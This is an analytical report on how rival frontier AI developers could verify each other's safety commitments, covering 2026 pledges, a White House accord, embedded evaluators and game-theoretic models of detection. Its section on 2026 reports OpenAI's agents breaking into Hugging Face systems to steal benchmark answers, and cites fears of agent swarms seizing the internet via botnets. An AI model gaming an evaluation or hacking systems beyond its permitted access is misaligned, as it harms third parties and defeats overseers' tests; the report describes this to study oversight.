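# Verifying that rival AI developers keep mutual safety commitments

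## The commitments AI developers share, and what checking one involves

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok and which recent press accounts also call SpaceXAI or SpaceX. These companies compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. Since 2023 they have also made public promises about safety, many in similar terms. In this report, a "commitment" is any such promise, whether or not a law enforces it.

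A developer that keeps a safety promise usually loses time. If it holds a model back for another month of tests and a competitor does not, the competitor may take its customers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. The companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once. The value of a shared commitment therefore depends a good deal on whether one developer can find out what another is doing.

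### What the promises cover

The commitments cover each stage of a model's life. Those on training cover which risks a company looks for while it builds a model, and sometimes how much computing it uses. This is usually measured as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others committed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and at deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*.

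Testing commitments cover what a company measures before it proceeds and who does the measuring. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

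Promises about public release set conditions for making a model available to customers. The Seoul signatories accepted that they might have to abandon a model they could not build or deploy safely. Internal deployment is a separate matter because a developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. In security commitments, a company may promise to protect the files that contain a trained model from theft, or to keep its models from escaping and breaking into other people's computers. The newest commitments concern how fast a company makes its models more capable from one generation to the next.

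Some of these promises require an action, such as running a test or publishing a plan. Others are negative commitments, such as promises not to train a model above a certain size, not to release it, or not to use it internally. A company can prove that it ran a test by showing the test report, but it has no comparable document to prove that it did not train a model.

Developers make almost all of these commitments separately, to the public or to a government, rather than in contracts with each other. Each developer usually writes its own detailed version. After Seoul, for example, more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety and security plans, and Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy, first released in 2023, as its version. Two firms can therefore make the same promise and mean different things by it. Neither gains a right to inspect the other, or to claim damages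 if the other breaks its promise.

Governments have mostly presented these arrangements as provisional. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out an early round of commitments under President Biden, described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Three years later, developers were still making new commitments voluntarily. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles commit developers to a "human-centred approach" to AI. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken that commitment. Part of the difficulty of checking a commitment therefore comes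 from its wording, even when no one is hiding anything.

### Checking a promise and punishing a breach

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a company kept a commitment. Enforcement is the consequence if it did not, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract, or a rival's decision to drop its own restraint. Either can exist without the other. A company may face no penalty when its auditor finds a breach, and a legislature may set heavy fines for conduct that nobody can observe. Verification also doesn't establish whether the commitment was a good one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, holds that even the best safety practice Anthropic encourages others to copy is "woefully inadequate". That criticism would apply even if every company provably followed the practice.

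An observer watching a competitor can miss a broken promise, or raise a false alarm when the promise was kept. For example, a new data center might look like preparation for a forbidden training run. Economists call observation that is prone to both errors imperfect monitoring, and the term applies to nearly every method of watching an AI developer.

Even an observer who is usually right can raise as many false alarms as correct ones. Suppose a company breaks its commitment in one quarter out of ten, and an observer catches nine in ten breaches but also raises a false alarm in one in ten of the quarters without a breach. Over a hundred quarters, the observer would catch nine of the ten breaches and raise nine false alarms, so half of the alarms would be wrong. A rival that abandoned its own commitment after any alarm could therefore end the arrangement over a breach that never happened. Demanding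 stronger evidence before reacting would reduce that risk, but the rival would then let more real breaches pass.

Competitors must also decide how much to trust a company's own word. A press release that promises caution is close to cheap talk, meaning a statement the speaker loses nothing by making, even if it proves false. A company gives better evidence of its intentions when it visibly gives something up, though that evidence can be disputed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that his company has at many points sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. Even if this dispute were settled, competitors would learn only about Anthropic's past choices, and they need to know about the model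 it is training now.

### How the question became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the benchmark's answers. According to Fortune, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and had reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal tests. During those days, OpenAI could have sincerely but falsely stated that its models had attacked nobody. A check that guards only against lies would miss false reports that a developer believes to be true.

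In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would allow researchers to greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators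 should confirm that they had done so; he did not propose a halt.

His plan had three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing access close to that of an employee. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company; Amodei named METR, a research organization that tests AI models, as a candidate. The team checks whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess training processes as well as finished models.
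2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, antitrust law being the obvious obstacle, and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei called the first step the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's own staff. If evaluators are already in place when companies negotiate limits, each company will have some means of checking the others' promises before it has to rely on them. But this assumes that the evaluators see enough, and can report enough of it, to convince a competitor. Amodei's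 confidence that they can is not evidence, since he runs one of the companies being examined.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would follow. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that he, Amodei and Musk had all said within a few days that AI development needed to slow, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. It also listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles. Altman's promise was a statement of intent when he made it, and an outsider could test it only by seeing whether evaluators arrived at OpenAI and what the company let them examine.

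### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an executive order of the same day, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese developer took part.

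Under the accord each company should implement four layers of controls and audits. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) between them reproduce most of the text:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
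2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

An auditor under the third layer examines whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", meaning that they do what the company designed them to do. Two developers with very different controls could therefore both pass. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and update safety standards and best practices, which might reduce these differences over time. The reports go to the company's own directors, and the accord's stated purpose is to give confidence to each company, its customers and the public, with no mention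 of competitors.

The accord sets no penalties and names no enforcer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open whether Congress or regulators will later turn the four layers into law. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

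The September text had no dates, but in December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadlines make part of the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day a competitor may be able to learn whether OpenAI or Google has hired an auditor, but it will know much less about what the auditor has seen.

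Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, moved from voluntary steps towards law. It reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and outlined federal legislation on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last two would restrict what developers do, and would have no effect without the information about developers that the first three would produce. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed shielding companies from liability for harm merely because they had complied.

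### What a rival would have to see

Suppose two developers each promise not to train a model above a stated amount of compute until outside testers have cleared the previous one, and the first wants to know whether the second is keeping its promise. A public statement from the second is not enough, because it could make the same statement while breaking the promise. Opening its data center records would not reveal a facility it had left off its list of sites. The first developer therefore needs a declaration of every site, chip and model that the promise covers, and some reason to believe that the declaration is complete.

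The second developer could instead offer an attestation, a signed statement by a person, an institution or a device that some fact about a system is true. An auditor might sign one, or a chip might generate one automatically. The first developer will ask who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could examine, and whether the second developer had a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the published report. A government could check on behalf of both companies, but this helps neither of them if it keeps its findings secret. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter that urged Trump to release the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and objected to a confidential process.

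Direct access would answer many of these questions, but the second developer has good commercial reasons to refuse it, since the records that prove how it trained a model may also show a competitor how to copy it. If it refuses, verification requires some other proof that a skeptical rival would accept.

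## Game theory: when the chance of detection makes a promise credible

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can show how strong that proof has to be. The usual starting point is the pessimistic assumption that each developer keeps a promise only while doing so is profitable. Executives may well care about more than profit, but a rival cannot see their motives, and does not need to if the promise would hold even between firms that care only about profit.

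### What a bare statement can achieve

Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would enjoy a demanding job only if she could do it well, she will tell the employer the truth and can be believed. If the demanding job pays more and the employer cannot easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

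*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker with a limited motive to distort the truth can credibly report only the range that contains it. Suppose a developer knows how risky its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 on which outsiders consider every value equally likely. The developer would like them to believe a figure 0.1 below the true one, and for both sides the harm from an error grows with its square. Outsiders could not trust exact figures, because the developer would shade them down, outsiders would correct for the shading, and the developer would shade them further. They can trust a choice between two broad messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7". Outsiders would estimate the risk at 0.35 after hearing the first and 0.85 after hearing the second. A developer whose true figure is 0.8 would like them to believe 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than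 to 0.35, so it tells the truth. If it wanted to understate the risk by 0.25 or more, outsiders could believe nothing it said.

A promise about future conduct is harder to believe because the speaker can later break it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
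| A restrains | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 6, 6 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each developer does best by doing what the other does. If A promises restraint and B believes it, B restrains, and A then gains by keeping its word (10 against 8). Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. Now raise the payoff to racing alone from 8 to 15:

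| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| A races | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so B knows that A would break any promise of restraint. Both therefore race and end with 6, although each would have had 10 if both had held back.

Even in the stag hunt, talk may achieve less than it seems to. A developer that secretly plans to race gets 8 if its rival restrains itself and only 6 if its rival races, so it too will promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He wrote that an agreement in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000). Farrell and Rabin took the objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good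 deal. In the laboratory, Clark, Kay and Sefton found that it did help, though much less where Aumann's objection applied (*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, 1997).

The objection also applies to invitations to cooperate over time. Farrell and Rabin consider a firm that tells its only competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Even a firm that plans to cheat would want its competitor to accept. Likewise, when the chief executives Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for the whole industry to slow development in September 2026, each could have been sincere, but a developer that hoped to gain ground while the others slowed would have had reason to make the same call.

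Which table fits the AI industry depends largely on how dangerous racing is. According to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, which resembles the stag hunt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on where the risk falls relative to two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, which depends on how much profits grow when both firms advance together, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. Above the upper cutoff, which depends on what a firm gains by advancing alone, they can keep to a safe pace, and all-out racing by both is no longer stable. Between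 the cutoffs, either outcome can persist, and one firm cannot secure the safe pace just by slowing down.

### How much detection is enough

Repetition can make a promise credible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the developers play the second game every quarter and agree that, after any alarm, both will race permanently. Let c be the payoff per period when both comply (10), d the payoff to a developer that cheats in secret (15), and p the payoff after the agreement collapses (6). Let D be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with this one, q the chance per period of catching a cheat, and f the chance per period of a false alarm when both comply.

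After a collapse, a developer earns p in every period, which is worth p/(1 − D) in total. The total value V of complying is this period's payoff plus the weighted value of what comes next:

V = c + D[(1 − f)V + f × p/(1 − D)]

Subtracting p/(1 − D) from both sides and rearranging shows how much better complying is than permanent racing: (c − p)/(1 − D(1 − f)). The same steps for a developer that cheats until someone catches it give (d − p)/(1 − D(1 − q)). Compliance therefore pays if

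(c − p)/(1 − D(1 − f)) ≥ (d − p)/(1 − D(1 − q))

With D at 0.9 and no false alarms, the left side is 4/0.1, or 40. The right side is 9/(0.1 + 0.9q), which falls to 40 when q reaches about 0.14. A one-in-seven chance of detection per quarter is enough to deter cheating, because a developer that cheats gains an extra 5 each quarter but risks losing an agreement worth 40.

Solving for q makes the cost of false alarms plain. If R stands for (d − p)/(c − p), here 2.25, the condition becomes

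q ≥ R × f + (R − 1)(1 − D)/D

Each percentage point added to the chance of a false alarm raises the chance of detection needed to keep a promise credible by 2.25 points, because a developer that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

| Weight on the next period (D) | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% | 25% |
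| 0.8 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 95% |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

An agreement that meets the condition can still end because of false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent per quarter, two developers that never cheat will end their agreement after 20 quarters on average, and its advantage over permanent racing falls from 40 to about 28.

A temporary punishment reduces this loss. The observer in the earlier example catches nine in ten breaches and raises a false alarm in one in ten of the quarters without a breach. With these payoffs, the developers could respond to an alarm by racing for three quarters and then returning to restraint, and neither would gain by cheating. The agreement would then be worth about 32 more than permanent racing, compared with 21 if the first alarm ended it. Some cartels have used price wars in this way, ending them by raising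 prices again. The calculation assumes that AI developers can also return to where they were, but they probably cannot, because each keeps the more capable model it trained while racing.

### When a few months' lead could decide the contest

The weight D depends on patience and on the chance that there will be a next period worth waiting for. Suppose a developer is patient enough for a weight of 0.9, but each quarter there is a 40 percent chance that someone will settle the contest permanently. D is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. With these payoffs, no rate of detection deters cheating once D is below about 0.56, because the cheat has already gained by the time it is caught. Even with D at 0.9, certain detection fails to deter cheating once a quarter of secret cheating is worth more than 46, compared with 10 for compliance. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote in *The Role of Cooperation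 in Responsible AI Development* that if AI progress is very rapid, responsible development may be more like a game that firms play once than one they repeat.

Slow detection has the same effect as a low D. If evidence arrives only after several quarters, the cheater collects the higher payoff throughout, and the later punishment counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, a payoff six quarters away has a weight of about 0.53. In this example, an inspection every eighteen months would therefore fail to deter cheating even if it caught every violation, while a quarterly inspection would need to catch only one in seven.

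Fudenberg and Koh find a similar limit when firms can hide a model until they deploy it. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheating firm build too large a lead before its rival responds. Internal deployment therefore matters to any agreement about pace, since a developer that uses its best models only in-house can extend the delay for as long as it likes.

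Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses such a limit in months. He models a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other in AI. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries and there would be fewer and fewer left to copy. But both countries keep installing computers during the pause, so a follower that began cheating two years into it would need only 5.7 months.

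In Gan's example, monitoring deters cheating if it has a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret program before the follower catches up, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. As the time left before the follower catches up shortens, the monitoring must work faster and costs more. After 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain from the pause, though halving its price would extend the limit to 31.8 months. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these time limits are not forecasts.

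Closely matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equally capable, a cheater moves ahead at once, so monitoring can deter it only if it needs a substantial lead, not just first place, for a decisive advantage. The leading AI companies are probably closer to this case than to Gan's main one.

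Negotiators can also try to reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. In the formula above, a smaller gain from cheating means a lower d. With D at 0.9 and no false alarms, lowering d from 15 to 12 would cut the necessary detection rate from 14 percent to about 6 percent.

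### Whether it is safer to know more about a rival

More information has helped in every case so far, but it does not always help in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

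For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know both. With full information, the leading team knows how close its rival is and cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. If it leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Total ignorance is always safest in this model, but when enmity and the maximum capability are both low, sharing information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With both at 0.5, sharing lowers the risk from 78 percent to 67 percent.

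These results depend on strong assumptions. The teams choose their safety levels once, cannot respond to each other afterwards, and have no agreement to enforce. The first team to build the AI wins, and a team can always improve its chances by dropping precautions. The information also concerns a rival's capability rather than whether it has kept a promise. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

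Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, start from that need for trust. In their analysis, a developer should cooperate if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, and the payoffs determine how likely that has to be. In the stag hunt above, the threshold is two-thirds, the probability at which restraint and racing both yield 7⅓ on average. The threshold falls if mutual cooperation yields more, if a developer loses less by restraining itself alone, if it gains less by exploiting a rival's restraint, or if a race is worse for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough, so the payoffs have to change.

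Openness can raise trust, and Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals become more open in small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating at any one step. They don't recommend full openness, since some information is private or could be misused. They also discuss industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and impose meaningful penalties.

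The two papers are compatible if a developer can prove that it kept its promise without revealing how close it is to its rivals. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company ran every promised safety test without publishing the model's scores. This is harder for promises about pace or training compute, because proof that a company has stayed below a limit also reveals roughly how far it has got. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the favorable case, in which reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy human-level AI for a long time, so the leader can put safety first. A wide gap also makes the leader careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the same monitoring could show that the rival is very close, which could speed up the race unless an agreement already restrains both developers.

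### How well the models fit the industry

Most of these models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker, but the White House Accord has five developers among its signatories. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance per quarter of setting off a false alarm, and any alarm ends the agreement. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 23 percent a quarter, and the agreement would last little more than a year on average even if nobody cheated. With the earlier payoffs and D at 0.9, the chance of catching a given cheat would have to be about 57 percent. A larger agreement therefore needs either much more accurate monitoring or a milder response to a single alarm.

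*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, but would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory slows to the common pace, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less. Gan also applies the model to the accord, which has audits but no limit on speed. The audits can lower risk by improving safety work, but they do not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by going faster.

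Investors may keep a company's leaders from choosing restraint. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argues that this capital is a bet on rapid development. A chief executive's promise is then credible only if the board and the investors are willing to accept it.

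In the models, developers also know each other's payoffs. In practice they disagree about how dangerous AI is, so one may face the stag hunt while its rival faces the prisoner's dilemma. The first developer would restrain itself if it expected the same in return. But if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would rather race alone, its trust falls below the two-thirds threshold and it races too. The rival cannot reassure it by saying that it fears disaster, because it would say so whichever game it faced. Askell and colleagues concede that companies could defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety, and that it may be unclear whether a company is complying with an agreement.

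Deterrence also depends on whether developers would resume racing after a breach. In the worked example, both would do better by returning to restraint than by racing forever, so a cheat may expect its rival to forgive it. The threat to race is even weaker if racing is very dangerous. In his model of two countries, Gan also tries a scenario in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe, and the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.4.

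Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion from Gan about high risk. In their model, when the risk is high, firms can keep to a safe pace no matter how long a cheater can hide its AI models, because the cheater fears the disaster too. The conclusions differ because the two models make different assumptions about cheating. In Gan's model, a cheater cannot stop once it has started, and if it survives, it wins strategic control unless its rival resumes racing in time to contest it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can stop at any time and that a lead brings only higher profits.

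The pressure that makes it hard for AI companies to promise restraint may also make their threats to race more believable. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments would probably speed up again if it caught a rival cheating. The threat is less convincing from a developer that has sincerely warned the public that racing could be catastrophic.

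## Which commitments can be checked, and why promises not to act are the hardest

The chance of detecting a breach, which modelers choose for themselves in game-theoretic models, depends in practice mostly on what the developers promised. If a company promises to publish a safety report by 1 March, any competitor can easily detect a breach on 2 March. If it promises not to use a new model in its own research, competitors may never detect a breach. Companies that distrust each other can therefore rely only on promises whose breach would leave enough evidence, and those may not be the promises that would reduce the risk most.

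*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines agreements between states and sets two kinds aside. Some need no verification system because everyone can see the result, as when a developer publishes a model or a shipment of chips arrives. Others can't be verified even in theory because they concern beliefs or intentions. A promise to "take safety seriously" is of this second kind. Most of the commitments that AI developers share fall between the two.

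| Commitment | Evidence it leaves | Who can see the evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report | The report and its date | Anyone | Whether the report is true and complete |
| Run a named test before release | Test records and results | The company and its testers, and others if they publish | How well they ran the test, and whether they tested the model that the company released |
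| Do not release a model | Its absence from the market | Customers and rivals | Whether selected partners have access |
| Do not train above a compute limit | Records of chips, power and computing jobs | The company, and in part its suppliers | Whether the records cover every site and every run |
| Do not use a model internally | Access logs and the knowledge of staff | The company and any embedded evaluators | What the staff used the model for |
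| Slow the pace | Plans, training logs and release dates | The company; rivals see only the release dates | How fast the company would otherwise have gone |

Even a promise to run a test is harder to check than it looks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that recur in companies' safety plans, including an intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their abilities. A company could run the right test on schedule but put in too little effort to find anything, and its records would still look complete.

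Promises not to act are just as common in these plans. METR's list includes promises to stop deploying a model and to stop developing it if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has suitable safeguards.

### Proving that something did not happen

Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds and still leave doubt. Companies are in the same position. If a company says it did not train a model above the limit, the training log from a single oversized run is enough to refute the claim, while clean records from 20 data centers are not enough to prove it if there is a twenty-first.

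Proving that a company has kept a promise not to act requires a complete declaration of the sites, chips and models the promise covers, and a search for anything the company may have left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work the same way. Inspectors check that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, then try to rule out undeclared uses by accounting for all the computing in known data centers and looking for hidden ones.

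The search is easier because computing power is finite. As Harack and colleagues note, the more of it inspectors can account for, the less remains for forbidden work. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and inspectors can establish what 95 percent of them did. The other 5,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month. If the developer promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, those chips would need about 19 months to exceed that limit. Inspectors could therefore rule out a breach for a year and a half without knowing what every chip did. The calculation fails if the developer has chips it did not declare, so inspectors still have to look for them.

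A promise not to train a large model is at least hard to break in complete secrecy. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and such projects need buildings, electricity and staff. But Harack and colleagues argue that outside observers can tell roughly how large a data center is but not what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model, serve customers or do something unrelated to AI. Outside evidence can show that a company was able to break its promise without showing that it did. Rivals must also agree on what counts as one training run. After its initial training, a model usually goes through further rounds that improve its reasoning or adapt it to particular tasks, and a company that left these out of its total could in good faith report a much lower figure than its rival would.

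A promise not to release a model is much easier to check, because rivals can sign up as customers and see whether it is available. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that it would slow development of its Astra model and expand testing before any release, until it had the right safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the US government about the delay. By 8 September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had begun rolling the model out. Competitors could tell almost to the day when the rollout began, but they could not see whether the safeguards had met the condition OpenAI had set.

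The word "release" also needs a definition. Anthropic gives versions of its models with reduced safeguards to outside evaluators and some early-access partners, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A rival might count that as a release even if Anthropic did not, and a customer looking at Anthropic's public products would see no sign of it.

Promises about the internal use of models leave the least evidence outside the company. In November 2026, Anthropic promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's products would look the same if it broke this promise. Outsiders often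 learn about internal models only because the developer mentions them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), for example, notes two that were mentioned in a document Anthropic published in August.

Someone inside the company could check part of the promise by using access logs to see which employees and automated agents used the new model during the 14 days. The purpose of their work is harder to establish. An engineer might ask the model to fix a fault in the software that runs training jobs, which would make the company's systems more reliable and its next model quicker to train. An evaluator would also need to know who decides whether a model "advances the frontier" and when training ended, since developers often keep adjusting a model after the main run.

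In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (quoted in Willison, 2026) suggested a stricter rule of the same kind, though he does not want to slow AI down. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could. Any outsider with an account could check that the model was available, but only the company's internal records could show that it was not using the model for that work.

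Those records are improving because OpenAI and Anthropic want to catch misbehaving AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier models as agents. An embedded evaluator could use the logs from this monitoring to check a promise about internal use, to the extent that the logs are complete.

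### What an inspection gives away

A competitor could also learn a great deal from a complete declaration and the logs supporting it. Arms control agreements face the same problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. Two states may then keep arming even though both would prefer a treaty and would have complied with it.

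Harack and colleagues build on this argument with several examples. Inspectors who count the nuclear weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack the base. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security forces against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to examine civilian biotechnology companies and might have seen their trade secrets.

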